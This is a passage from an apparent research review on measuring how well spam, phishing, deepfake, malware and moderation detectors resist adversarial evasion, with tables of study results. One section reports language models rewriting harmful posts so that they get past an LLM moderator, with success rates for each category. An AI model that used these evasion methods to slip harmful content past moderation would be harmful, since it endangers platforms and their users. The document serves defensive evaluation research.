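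A small panel can also miss a rare weakness altogether. Suppose that 10% of all detectors are fragile and pass 90% of altered messages, while the rest pass 10%. The true average is 18%. A random panel of four has a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of containing no fragile detector, in which case its mean is 10% and nothing in the results shows that fragile detectors exist. One fragile detector raises the mean to 30%, so no panel of four can match the true average. A tester would need 29 detectors for a 95% chance of including at least one fragile detector.

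### Related detectors count for less

The calculations above treat each detector as separate evidence, but many of the detectors are related. At least five of the seven text-message models are versions of BERT or of DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT. If a weakness comes from BERT, testing five versions is not much more informative than testing one.

Kohli measures this redundancy with a formula from survey sampling:

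Effective number = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

where *r* is the average correlation between pairs of panel members. If the members are unrelated, *r* is 0 and the effective number is *k*. If they are identical, *r* is 1 and the whole panel counts as one. Kohli's nine language models came from seven families, yet their mistakes had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel counted as about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an endless supply of models would count as only about 2.6.

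Larger panels in other studies did little better. *SynthAVE* (2026) checked product labels for online shops with 21 combinations of models and prompts, which were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Mistakes correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a model from a new family added more than another from a family already on the panel. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), 32 models were equivalent to about two judges on tasks like Kohli's.

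None of these studies altered the items to evade the models, so their correlations may not apply to spam detectors. They also measured whether models make mistakes on the same items, which directly affects the all-evaded share. The uncertainty of a panel mean depends on whether related detectors have similar evasion rates. The formula works for both quantities if *r* is the correlation relevant to each. If the evasion rates of the seven text-message models had a correlation of 0.3, the panel would count as 2.5 independent detectors, and the true uncertainty would be larger than ±25 points.

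Testers can reduce the redundancy by choosing detectors that differ from one another, even if some are less accurate. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* reports that a panel's accuracy and effective size both improved when models that ranked between 15th and 32nd on their own replaced some of the strongest models, which made similar mistakes. A spam panel could include a word-count filter or a model of account behaviour alongside several language models.

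### Choosing a summary for the decision

Readers can calculate most summaries from a short table of each detector's clean miss rate, evasion rate and false positive rate. But to calculate the share of messages that evade several detectors, they need the result for every message on every detector. Salman and colleagues partly fill this gap by publishing voting results, which few evaluations do.

Still, a company comparing dozens of alterations or detectors needs something shorter than a table, and the mean is a useful summary. It is the probability that a randomly chosen altered message passes a randomly chosen detector in the panel, so it is a good measure of a sender's chance of getting a message through without knowing which of the detectors the recipient uses. It also allows a fair comparison of two alterations across the same detectors, and it does not tend to rise or fall just because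 the panel grows.

The worst-detector rate and the all-evaded share depend on panel size. Adding a detector can raise the worst-detector rate but not lower it, and can lower the all-evaded share but not raise it. When messages used look-alike characters, 54.8% evaded all of the study's top three models, 18.1% evaded all of the top five and 16.6% evaded all seven. Comparing the all-evaded shares of a panel of three and a panel of seven would therefore be misleading.

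The mean is also less sensitive to one odd result than the worst-detector rate is. Without maria_roberta, the mean for invisible characters falls from 30.1% to 21.3%, but the worst-detector rate falls from 82.4% to 44.4%. The 82.4% comes entirely from maria_roberta, whose results on unaltered spam contradict each other. A tester should check the worst detector for setup mistakes before reporting its rate.

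If the result is real, though, the worst-detector rate matters most to anyone responsible for every user. A vendor may sell several detectors to different customers, and a good average doesn't help the customer with the weakest one. The median would be a poor choice here because one detector can fail badly without changing it. With invisible characters, the median is 19.4%, and it would stay the same if maria_roberta missed every message.

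An upper quantile, such as the rate that 90% of detectors stay below, is less sensitive to a single extreme detector than the worst-detector rate. But it needs a fairly large panel, and is more useful with dozens of detectors, when several lie above it. With seven detectors and invisible characters, two common ways of calculating the 90th percentile give 59.6% and 82.4%.

For a platform that runs several detectors on every message and blocks anything that one of them flags, the all-evaded share measures what gets through. The low rates come with more false positives, which accumulate across detectors. Flagging a message when any of the seven text-message models flagged it would wrongly flag 13.9% of legitimate messages, compared with 0.82% for the top three models. The all-evaded share is the wrong measure for a platform where a light first detector can clear messages by itself, because that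 detector's evasion rate sets a minimum for what gets through.

A platform that follows the majority vote of its detectors needs to measure the share of attacks that evade more than half of them. For look-alike characters, this share was 75.3%, compared with a mean evasion rate of 59.3% across the seven detectors, so voting missed more attacks than picking one detector at random would on average. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) found a similar weakness in systems that look for attacks in network traffic. The researchers altered attack records to fool one neural network, then combined nine of the most accurate detectors, including that network. A majority vote let through 60% of the altered attacks because several of the detectors had the same weaknesses.

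An average over alterations can also hide how much the results vary. The combined detectors in that study missed as much as 98% of the attacks altered with one method and as little as 9% of those altered with another. The researchers therefore report the median, standard deviation and range of success rates alongside the mean when they compare methods. They also propose a "Robustness Index" that combines evasion with two measures of accuracy. The combined detectors averaged 0.74 out of 1 on this index even though they let through 52% to 60% of the altered attacks. Without the separate figures, which the study also provides, a reader might take 0.74 for a fairly good result.

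Combining different tests into one score also requires evidence that the score ranks systems consistently. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) examined a composite safety score for language models, based on four benchmarks and four scaffolds. The 95% interval for the score's reliability ran from 0 to 0.88, so it could be anything from useless to very good. More than half of the variation came from models doing well on some benchmarks and badly on others, much as mrm8488_bert does with the two character alterations. The researchers concluded that their data did not support using a single score when deciding whether to release a model.

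An equal average over detectors can also misstate the danger to the public, because some detectors protect far more people than others. Weighting each detector by the number of messages it screens gives the share of altered messages that would get through if senders spread them across detectors in the same proportions. If maria_roberta screened 70% of messages and the other six models 5% each, the weighted evasion rate for invisible characters would be 64%. If it screened only 1% and the others shared the rest equally, the rate would be 22%. Platforms know how many messages each of their own detectors screens, but outside researchers rarely do, and for freely downloadable models perhaps nobody does.

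## How the choice of surrogate changes the score

A detector can do well in an evasion test because it is robust, or because the tester developed the alterations on a very different surrogate. Telling these explanations apart requires many surrogates and many targets. The clearest experiment used detectors of deepfakes, which are images of people generated or altered with AI. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 detectors and used each as both a surrogate and a target.

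The 60 detectors cover every combination of six neural-network architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. Before learning to spot deepfakes, each network received general training, called pretraining, on either ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, or a face-recognition task. Four of the training sets each contained one type of deepfake, such as swapped faces, and the fifth contained all four types.

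Mamede and colleagues altered 2,000 deepfakes to evade each of 60 detectors, once with each of two attacks, and tested the resulting 240,000 images on every detector. This gives 60 × 59 = 3,540 pairs of a surrogate and a different target. One attack, AutoAttack, combines several standard methods. The other, CW–EOT, is designed to find changes that still work after the image has been slightly shifted, rotated or resized. Both could change each pixel by at most about 3% of its range. The results are conditional evasion rates.

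### One random surrogate or the best of many

| Surrogates the attacker can use | AutoAttack | CW–EOT | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, picked at random | 7.21% | 19.52% | – |
| Best for each image, without the target's architecture or full set of training deepfakes | 29.71% | 62.59% | 64.48% |
| Best for each image, from all 59 other detectors | 91.90% | 90.01% | 96.37% |

Both attacks fooled the surrogates themselves more than 99.7% of the time, so weak attacks don't explain the low figures for a random surrogate. Those figures apply to an attacker who picks one of the other 59 detectors without knowing which is a good surrogate for the target, uses it to develop one alteration, and sends the result once.

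An image counts as a success in the 64.48% rate if any version of it passes, whichever allowed surrogate and attack produced it. An attacker would need the target's verdicts to choose the right version, so Mamede and colleagues describe the rate as an upper bound, not as what an attacker could expect without feedback.

No single surrogate has to come close to 64% for this to happen. If 20 surrogates each got a different 5% of the images past a target, the average would be 5%, but the best version of every image would pass. Maho and colleagues propose using a few queries to find one good surrogate. An attacker who then used that surrogate for every image would have a success rate between the average and the upper bound.

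The study's rules allow 30 surrogates for a target trained on one type of deepfake and 40 for a target trained on all four. With two attacks, that makes 60 or 80 versions of each image. An attacker could reach a 64.48% success rate by sending the versions one at a time until one passed, needing only a yes or no each time. But about 35.5% of the images fail in every version, and each of those would take all 60 or 80 tries. The attacker would therefore average at least 22 tries per image, even if every success came on the first try. Dropping AutoAttack would halve the number of versions and lower the success rate by less than two percentage points.

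A platform that flags failed attempts and suspends accounts would make this harder. Some attackers might need fewer tries because they learn from each response. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) reports an average of three queries per image with 20 surrogates, using a method that reweights the surrogates after each response from the target. However, *TransferBench*, by Brau, Pintor and colleagues, compared eight methods of this kind, including that one, with simple attacks that never query the target, and the simple attacks did better. Querying the target added little or nothing across the 17 settings tested, some of which used surrogates unlike the target. Three queries is therefore probably too low an estimate for an attacker who knows little about the target.

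The 64.48% upper bound also applies only to changes developed on one surrogate at a time. Yuan and colleagues found that changes to text transferred much better when developed on a small group of models together. An attacker with several surrogates might therefore do better than the averages, even with a single try.

On the other hand, the allowed surrogates had more in common with the target than a real attacker's surrogates might. All 60 detectors learned from the same authentic images, and half of the allowed surrogates had the same kind of pretraining as the target.

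Many of the detectors were also weak. Their AUROC averaged 0.75 on a mixture of all four types of deepfake, where guessing would give 0.5, although those trained on a single type averaged 0.93 on that type. A weak detector may catch many images by a narrow margin, which would make it easier to evade. Mamede and colleagues set each detector's threshold to balance false positives and false negatives, so false positive rates may also differ between targets.

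### What the surrogate and the target share

Two detectors with the same architecture may also have the same training data, so a simple average can mix up the effects of the two similarities. To isolate the effect of architecture, Mamede and colleagues grouped pairs of detectors by the pretraining and training data of both detectors. Within each group, they compared pairs that shared an architecture with pairs that didn't, then averaged the differences across groups. They measured the effects of the other similarities the same way. The table shows how many percentage points each similarity added to the evasion rate, with 95% intervals in brackets.

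| Shared by surrogate and target | AutoAttack | CW–EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 (18.9 to 25.8) | 13.5 (9.7 to 17.3) |
| Kind of pretraining | 9.4 (7.6 to 11.2) | 21.3 (16.4 to 26.1) |
| Training deepfakes | 3.2 (1.7 to 4.7) | 19.0 (14.6 to 23.5) |
| Broad family of architecture only | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.8) | 7.1 (4.4 to 9.9) |

All four similarities helped both attacks, but which helped most depended on the attack. An attacker using AutoAttack benefits most from knowing the target's architecture, while one using CW–EOT benefits more from matching its pretraining or training data. Mamede and colleagues suggest that the attacks exploit different kinds of alignment between detectors. Their suggestion fits the theory that transfer depends on how similarly two detectors respond to the same change, but they did not measure gradients to test it.

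With CW–EOT, evasion rates averaged 27% to 33% between detectors with the same kind of pretraining and 6% to 12% between detectors with different kinds. This gap matters because developers often build detectors on the same few public models. Most of the text-message models that Salman and colleagues tested derive from BERT, so a spammer who chose a BERT model as a surrogate would often match the target's pretraining by chance.

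Text classifiers show a similar gap. In the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, BERT-type models misclassified 39.6% of the news stories altered to fool another BERT-type model, but only about 17% of those altered to fool models that take whole words as input. BERT-type models share an architecture, a way of dividing text and much of their pretraining, and this result doesn't show which of the three accounts for the gap.

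A tester can't rely on one good surrogate for every target. Mamede and colleagues found no evidence that either kind of pretraining, or training on all four types of deepfake, made a detector a better surrogate in general. The evidence on size is also mixed. Demontis and colleagues found that simple surrogates worked better, but *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), which tried 18 surrogates on image classifiers, found that transfer did not steadily rise or fall with network depth.

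The score also depends partly on chance. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) compared two surrogates that differed only in their random starting weights, and the attacks developed on them had the same outcome for just 80% to 82% of the images. Mamede and colleagues trained each detector only once, so they could not measure this effect. It should largely cancel out in an average over thousands of pairs, but not in a test with one surrogate.

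### Mismatched surrogates for malware

The choice of surrogate mattered less, but still considerably, in tests of Android malware detectors. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) used seven learning algorithms, three sets of input features and two training periods, which gives 42 kinds of surrogate, 42 kinds of target and 1,764 surrogate-target pairs. The surrogate and the target had different training apps even when they matched in every other way. The attack only adds harmless code, so the malware keeps working.

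McFadden and colleagues compared two ways of using a surrogate. In the simpler one, the attacker alters an app until it evades the surrogate, then sends it to the target once. In the other, the attacker uses the surrogate to train a program that chooses alterations. The program can then try each app on the target up to 20 times, and it receives only the verdict each time.

| Difference between surrogate and target | Evaded, one try | Evaded, up to 20 tries | Average tries used, of 20 |
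|---|---|---|---|
| Training apps only | 59.4% | 96.6% | 3.6 |
| Training period | 59.4% | 96.6% | 3.6 |
| Learning algorithm | 44.7% | 87.4% | 5.8 |
| Input features | 42.5% | 78.8% | 7.6 |
| Period, algorithm and features | 41.3% | 73.0% | 8.5 |
| All 1,764 combinations | 43.3% | 78.8% | 7.4 |

Only the one-try results strictly measure transfer. In those results, evasion was 18 points lower with the worst-matched surrogates than with the best-matched. Feedback over up to 20 tries can make up for a poor surrogate. When period, algorithm and features all differed, it raised evasion from 41.3% to 73.0%, well above the one-try rate for even a matched surrogate.

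The targets again differ widely, which the averages don't show. The detector DRMD let through 4.2% of the apps in the one-try test when the surrogate differed from it in period, algorithm and features, and 41.1% when the attacker had up to 20 tries.

These rates cover only malware that every detector caught before it was altered. Detectors trained on apps from 2021 missed an average of 63.8% of the malware from 2022, so their test leaves out most of that year's malware.

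All the apps also came from Google Play, and each counted as malware if at least two antivirus engines on the scanning service VirusTotal flagged it. When McFadden and colleagues raised the minimum to four, the overall evasion rate with up to 20 tries rose from 78.8% to 94.1%. They attribute the rise partly to better surrogates, because cleaner labels make a detector easier to imitate, and partly to a larger test set. An attacker whose training labels came from somewhere else might achieve a lower evasion rate than any in the table.

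### The strongest attack depends on the models

Testers often pick an attack because it ranked first in an earlier comparison. Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, showed that such rankings may not hold for other models. They ran 12 attacks on 5,000 photographs, using up to seven surrogates and 18 targets. Earlier comparisons had mostly used convolutional networks, an older family of image model. The new tests added three other families, including transformers. The fooling rates below cover only images that fooled the surrogate.

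| Surrogate | Target | Attacks compared | Fooling rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | DenseNet-121 (convolutional) | LinBP and SGM | 92.9% and 84.6% |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | ViT-B/16 (transformer) | LinBP and SGM | 9.5% and 13.4% |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | ViT-S/16 (transformer) | TI and PGD | 6.3% and 3.8% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | ViT-S/16 (transformer) | TI and PGD | 39.8% and 57.6% |

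With the same surrogate, LinBP beats SGM on one target and loses to it on another. On ViT-S/16, changing only the surrogate reverses the ranking of TI and PGD and multiplies PGD's fooling rate by 15.

The surrogate also changes the panel mean. Images altered with an attack called DI fooled an average of 3.7 of the 18 models (a panel mean of 21%) when the surrogate was InceptionV3, and 9.5 (53%) when it was DeiT-B/16. Both counts include the surrogate itself.

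McFadden and colleagues found that the choice of surrogate can change which of two attacks on malware detectors works better. When surrogate and target matched, an older attack called EvadeDroid succeeded 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.6% for random alterations. Across all 1,764 combinations of surrogate and target, its success rate was 56.6%, below the 59.4% for random alterations. EvadeDroid keeps a change only if it lowers the detector's confidence. In this test it had to rely on the surrogate's confidence, which is a poor guide when the target works differently. Testing a detector with EvadeDroid and a badly matched surrogate would therefore reveal less about its weaknesses than altering the apps at random.

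### Changing the model that rewrites the posts

When a language model rewrites messages, the choice of that model can matter as much as the choice of surrogate. Jian and colleagues repeated their test with different attacking models, keeping Gemini 3.1 Pro as the moderator. Gemini's verdicts guided the rewriting, so the test used no surrogate. The table gives the share of posts that passed moderation with their harm still recognisable.

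| Category | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Qwen3-32B | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornographic content | 94.3% | 51.3% | 14.4% |
| Advertising that diverts users | 81.6% | 35.1% | 10.1% |
| Spam and flooding | 72.4% | 53.8% | 27.1% |
| Gambling and fraud | 71.2% | 35.3% | 7.1% |
| Abuse | 48.3% | 24.0% | 1.2% |
| All posts | 73.0% | 39.9% | 12.3% |

Gemini missed 37.1% of the same posts in their original form. Qwen's rewriting therefore raised the miss rate by less than three percentage points, and a sender who relied on GPT-5.5 would have evaded Gemini far more often by posting the originals.

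The result for GPT-5.5 mostly reflects its safety training. It refused, returned a warning or wrote a version that complied with the rules for 79.5% of requests. About 60% of the rest succeeded, which is much closer to DeepSeek's 73.0%, although the requests GPT-5.5 accepted may have been easier. One model filled every role on the attacking side, so when Jian and colleagues changed the surrogate, they also changed the model that judged whether the harm was still recognisable. Some of the difference may therefore come from a stricter judge.

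The choice of attacker even changed what looked like the moderator's weak point. The category that got through most often was pornographic content when the attacker was DeepSeek, and spam when it was Qwen or GPT-5.5.

Gemini was the moderator throughout, so the scores of 73.0%, 39.9% and 12.3% depend on both Gemini and the attacker. The scores for deepfakes and malware likewise depend on both the detector and the attacker. Two detectors are comparable only if they faced the same surrogates, attacks and number of tries, so reports should list all three with each score. If a platform has a score from only one surrogate, it can treat a high evasion rate as a warning, but a low rate is weak evidence of safety.

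### What must hold for spam text

Almost all the comparisons of many surrogates used images or Android apps. Jian and colleagues tested text, but they varied the rewriting model rather than the surrogate. Yuan and colleagues did vary the surrogate, but they used news stories and film reviews. The percentages for images and malware should therefore not be taken as estimates for spam.

Architecture, pretraining and training data could easily rank differently in importance for text than in the deepfake study, because senders can't alter text in tiny steps, and especially since the way a detector divides text into units has no counterpart in that study. The finding about pretraining would carry over only if spam detectors built on the same public language model kept some of its weaknesses after further training.

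The gap between a random surrogate and the best of many would carry over if different surrogates produced rewordings that worked on different messages, but extra surrogates would add little if their rewordings all worked on the same easy ones. The sender would also need to find out which versions arrived, and the platform would have to tolerate the failed attempts. Trying many surrogates may suit bulk spam better than deepfakes, because a version that passes can go to many people until the platform recognises it.

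The malware results are the closest comparison for padding a message with harmless words. Added code doesn't stop malware from running, but a reader may give up on a scam buried in unrelated text, so the results apply only if the padded message still persuades people.

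## Whether hardened detectors score better

A platform whose detector is easy to evade can retrain it, clean up messages before they reach the detector, or combine it with other detectors. A tester checks whether this hardening works by measuring evasion before and after the change while keeping everything else the same, including the harmful messages, the surrogates and the false positive rate.

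Developers usually retrain a detector through adversarial training, which means adding altered spam to the training data and labeling it as spam. If a tester then scores the detector on the same alterations, a good result shows only that the detector has learned those alterations, and a sender can switch to others. The tester therefore has to score the hardened detector on alterations its developers never used, in addition to holding out detectors.

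The tester also has to decide whether to develop the test alterations before or after the detector is hardened. Testing the new detector on messages that evaded the old one shows whether it stops evasions already in circulation. This is weaker evidence of how it will handle senders who practise again after the change, because they will look for whatever still works.

### Training on two alterations, testing on seven

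Salman and colleagues trained their own BERT model to detect spam text messages, then retrained it in two ways. One version was trained on spam altered in all the ways the study covers, and the other only on inserted letters and invisible characters, leaving out the other seven alterations. The table gives the percentage of spam each version missed.

| Alteration | Original BERT | Trained on two alterations | Trained on all |
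|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Inserted letters (one of the two) | 3.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Invisible characters (one of the two) | 5.1 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| Deleted letters | 4.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Swapped letters | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Visible symbols in place of letters | 3.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Word substitution | 2.8 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Spaces inside words | 5.9 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| Reversed display order | 13.5 | 5.8 | 1.8 |
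| Look-alike characters | 58.7 | 20.3 | 0.5 |

On the five held-out alterations most like inserted letters, including deleted letters and spaces, the part-trained model came within 2.3 percentage points of the fully trained one. It did much worse on look-alike characters, catching 79.7% of these messages, up from 41.3% before retraining but still 19.8 points short of the fully trained model. A tester who scored only the fully trained model would have reported a miss rate of 0.5% for look-alike characters, while the part-trained model, which was not trained on them, missed 20.3%.

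Salman and colleagues conclude that robustness carries over within a family of alterations but much less well between families. Their evidence is weaker than the gaps suggest, because the original BERT already caught at least 94% of the five similar alterations and had little room to improve. With spaces inside words, partial training cut the miss rate by 2.3 points, half the 4.6-point cut from full training. With look-alike characters, partial training achieved about two thirds of the possible improvement. The spacing result depends on only about nine messages, but it does not show that learning carried over better within the family.

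The study also gives no false positive rate for the part-trained model. That model missed less unaltered spam than the original, so it may simply flag more messages of every kind. Full training raised the false positive rate from 0.30% to 0.82%. The fully trained model's results may also be inflated, because the study says in one place that the spam used to retrain it came from the training set and in another that it came from the test set.

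### Ordinary training against a renewed attack

Jian and colleagues fine-tuned three small language models, each on 5,000 real, expert-labelled posts from a moderation platform. Half the posts were harmful, and they covered the same five categories as EvoHarmBench. The researchers then reran all twelve rounds of rewriting, using each fine-tuned model's own verdicts. The table shows the percentage of rewritten posts that evaded each model before and after fine-tuning.

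| Category | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornographic content | 98.6 → 79.0 | 98.6 → 89.9 | 97.7 → 96.4 |
| Abuse | 98.3 → 94.4 | 93.2 → 92.5 | 96.8 → 97.0 |
| Spam and flooding | 83.6 → 85.2 | 85.0 → 86.7 | 72.3 → 84.4 |
| Gambling and fraud | 99.7 → 99.9 | 99.5 → 99.8 | 99.3 → 99.9 |
| Advertising that diverts users | 83.5 → 86.9 | 81.7 → 88.3 | 88.6 → 86.9 |
| All posts | 92.2 → 89.1 | 91.2 → 91.4 | 90.6 → 92.5 |

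Fine-tuning lowered the average over the three models only slightly, from 91.3% to 91.0%. Qwen3-4B became noticeably better at catching pornographic content, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite became worse at catching spam. A platform concerned mainly with spam would have been better off without the fine-tuning.

These results do not show that retraining is useless. The training posts were ordinary moderation data, with no altered copies to teach the models about evasion, and the attacker could adapt to each model. Fine-tuning might have stopped rewrites developed on another detector, but the test did not measure that. The training also taught the models to answer only yes or no, while the benchmark requires a reason and a verdict, which may have reduced the benefit. Jian and colleagues also don't report how many unaltered posts the small models missed, so readers can't tell whether fine-tuning improved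 ordinary detection.

### Undoing character changes

Text normalisation puts a message into a standard form before it reaches the detector. Software can delete invisible characters, turn look-alike characters back into ordinary letters, correct spelling and separate words that a sender has run together. The detector then receives something close to the original message. Normalisation can't undo rewording, because a reworded message contains nothing to correct.

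Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, tested two normalisation steps, spelling correction and word splitting. They trained five classifiers on emails with basic cleaning, which included lower-casing and removing special characters, and again on emails that had also been normalised. With full access to each classifier, they altered 498 phishing emails to evade it, then cleaned the successful evasions and classified them again. The table shows the percentage caught the second time, first with basic cleaning and then with normalisation as well. DeepWordBug and TextBugger are published attack methods, and the last column is the researchers' own.

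| Classifier | DeepWordBug | TextBugger | Own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 15.8 → 94.2 | 35.9 → 55.9 | 14.5 → 93.6 |
| Neural network | 18.2 → 88.8 | 41.5 → 63.0 | 22.1 → 89.0 |
| Random forest | 15.5 → 87.3 | 32.6 → 77.9 | 18.2 → 88.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 16.9 → 46.7 | 16.8 → 39.1 | 14.8 → 44.2 |
| Support vector machine | 85.1 → 77.5 | 35.9 → 67.8 | 18.7 → 86.9 |

Normalisation helped in 14 of the 15 cases. The exception is the support vector machine against DeepWordBug, where the 85.1% score with basic cleaning may be a mix-up, because the emails in that test averaged 42.8 words, like the normalised ones, while those in the other basic-cleaning tests averaged 31.0. The support vector machine also did worse with normalisation against a fourth method, falling from 79.7% to 70.6%, but the results for that method contain errors. The random forest's figures repeat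 its DeepWordBug figures, and logistic regression's 71.8% should be 56% by the study's own counts.

Kulal and colleagues applied the cleaning step only after each attack had finished, so the attacker did not know about it. This reasonably models a sender who practises on a surrogate that does not clean its input. If the surrogate did clean its input, the sender would keep only the changes that survived, so cleaning would probably help the detector less.

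Normalisation can also reduce detection. When Kulal and colleagues tested the five classifiers on 88 phishing emails written by ChatGPT and Llama, four caught fewer with normalisation than without it. The detection rate for nearest neighbours, which labels an email according to the most similar training emails, fell from 93% to 47%. Only the neural network improved, from 98% to 100%. One possible reason for the losses is that spelling correction replaces unusual but genuine words, such as brand names, that the classifiers need as clues.

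### Flagging what any detector flags

A platform can also run several detectors and flag a message when any one of them does, which raises both detection and false positives. Salman and colleagues measured these effects with seven models they had trained. They also built a mixed combination by replacing the original BERT in their top three with the version trained on two alterations. The other two models were an LSTM and fastText, a fast classifier that uses words and word fragments.

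| Detector or combination | Look-alike characters missed | Spaces inside words missed | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 58.7% | 5.9% | 0.30% |
| LSTM | 27.6% | 50.3% | 2.90% |
| Original BERT, LSTM and fastText | 16.6% | 3.3% | 2.86% |
| All seven own models | 15.0% | 3.1% | 11.36% |
| Part-trained BERT | 20.3% | 3.6% | Not reported |
| Part-trained BERT, LSTM and fastText | 11.4% | 2.8% | 2.94% |

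The combination of three missed far fewer messages with look-alike characters than BERT alone. It did as well on them as the seven downloaded models together, with about a fifth as many false positives. Adding four more models barely helped and roughly quadrupled the reported false positive rate. The mixed combination did best, missing 11.4% according to the results table, although the study's text implies 8.6%.

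Some of the false positive rates can't be right. A combination of this kind can't wrongly flag more messages than its members do in total, but the rate given for all seven models combined is 11.36%, while their separate rates add up to only 6.4%. The rate for three models has a smaller problem, since it is slightly lower than the LSTM's own.

Even a false positive rate near 3% matters when spam is rare. If 5% of messages were spam, about 95% of the original BERT's flags would be correct, compared with 64% of the mixed combination's. Salman and colleagues therefore advise against the larger combinations for channels that carry bank alerts and one-time passwords, where blocking a legitimate message can lock someone out of an account.

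It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from combining models. Lowering BERT's own threshold until it wrongly flagged 2.94% of legitimate messages would also catch more altered spam. A fair test would compare the combination with BERT at that threshold, but the study does not include this comparison.

Requiring a majority reduces false positives, but it can lose much of the benefit of a hardened model. The mixed combination missed 51.4% of messages with look-alike characters when two of its three models had to agree. The part-trained BERT missed only 20.3% by itself, so the two weaker models often outvoted it.

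*Scam Shield* (Chang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) tests a system in which four simple classifiers label each message, and their label stands if they all agree. If they disagree, the message goes to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on ordinary scams, altered scams and legitimate messages. On a collection that included altered scams, the system caught 85% of scams, compared with 82% for the fine-tuned model alone. The share of flags that were correct rose from 89% to 95%. Together with the published accuracy, these figures imply that the false positive rate fell from very roughly 9% to 5%, so the gain in detection did not come from flagging more messages. The system also took less than half as long to run.

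However, Chang and colleagues do not say whether the test alterations differed from those in the training data, so the result may partly reflect alterations the system had already learned. Detection was also uneven, at 98% for loan scams but 73% for romance scams.

### What an improved average can hide

The phishing results look less uniform when the count includes every email. The earlier table covers only emails that evaded a classifier before the second cleaning. It leaves out emails the classifier had missed from the start, and normalisation changed the number of those too. The next table includes them for the researchers' own method. Its miss rates and false positive rates are calculated from the counts and accuracy figures that Kulal and colleagues published. Each cell shows the result for basic cleaning first and normalisation second.

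| Classifier | Unaltered phishing missed | Missed after attack and cleaning | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 12.0% → 11.0% | 74.7% → 15.9% | 3.8% → 4.4% |
| Neural network | 7.6% → 12.7% | 50.8% → 21.1% | 3.6% → 5.5% |
| Random forest | 16.3% → 36.5% | 58.6% → 40.8% | 5.5% → 2.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 16.5% → 52.6% | 31.5% → 64.3% | 3.7% → 1.1% |
| Support vector machine | 7.8% → 15.7% | 62.9% → 25.7% | 5.9% → 5.5% |
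| Mean | 12.0% → 25.7% | 55.7% → 33.5% | 4.5% → 3.8% |

Average evasion fell by 22 points, but the miss rate for nearest neighbours doubled, and it went from being the hardest of the five classifiers to evade with basic cleaning to the easiest with normalisation. Against TextBugger, the average only went from 48.2% to 47.6%, but the support vector machine's miss rate fell from 59.2% to 30.5%, while that of nearest neighbours rose from 34.3% to 68.3%. A company that read only the averages would therefore misjudge how normalisation affects some of the classifiers against both methods.

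The false positive rates also changed, which makes the results harder to interpret. Nearest neighbours flagged fewer emails of every kind after normalisation, so a lower threshold would recover some of the phishing it missed. The neural network flagged more legitimate emails than before, which may explain part of its improvement. Logistic regression gives the clearest evidence that normalisation helps, because its miss rate fell by 59 points while its false positive rate rose by less than one. To compare all five fairly, a tester would reset each threshold after hardening to restore the earlier false positive rate.

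## Tests of services in use and reports on real senders

Most of the experiments described above used detectors that the researchers ran themselves. A working service usually combines several detectors and may use information about the sender that text classifiers don't receive, so its evasion rate can be higher or lower than in laboratory tests. A few researchers have tested such services directly, and security companies publish reports on how senders try to evade detection.

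### The file-type classifier in Gmail

In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked one part of the system that screens Gmail attachments for malware. They worked for Google and Google DeepMind, and the Gmail team had given permission.

The screening starts with a fast scan for known malware. One or more classifiers then identify the file's type, and a scanner that specialises in that type examines the file. One of the classifiers is Magika, a neural network that reads 1,536 bytes from the beginning, middle and end of a file. If Magika mistakes a PDF for something else, the PDF may go to a scanner that can't recognise malicious PDFs. The study's success rates measure how often Magika misidentified files, not how often malware reached an inbox.

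Gmail used the exact Magika model that Google had published, so attacks developed on the public copy were white-box attacks, not tests of transfer. Changing five bytes fooled Magika on 90% of the test files, and 13 bytes were enough when the files also had to keep working.

Nasr and colleagues measured transfer by supposing that Google kept a retrained version private. They collected about 20 million files resembling Google's training data and used them to train surrogates of the same design with different random starting weights. With 10 changed bytes, alterations developed on one surrogate fooled the private version 35% of the time, compared with at least 90% for a direct attack. Alterations developed on many surrogates at once did almost as well as a direct attack. There was a similar gap between one surrogate and many in the deepfake experiments.

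The researchers then tried three ways to make the private version harder to attack through surrogates. They changed its architecture, changed which parts of the file it read, and retrained the public version so that its gradients pointed away from the private version's, as the gradient theory suggests. All three changes weakened attacks that used a single surrogate, but an attacker who trained many surrogates regained much of the lost success.

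Adversarial training against changes of 10 bytes lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training against changes of 15 bytes lowered it to below 90%. Changes larger than those used in training still succeeded almost every time.

The defence Google adopted uses a secret key and one round of AES, a standard encryption method, to scramble the bytes before they reach the classifier. An attacker can train surrogates with other keys but doesn't know the real one. Even with 512 surrogates, the attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

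| Attack | Bytes changed | Files misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| On an exact copy of the target | 5 | 90% |
| On an exact copy, leaving the file working (seven formats) | 13 | 90% |
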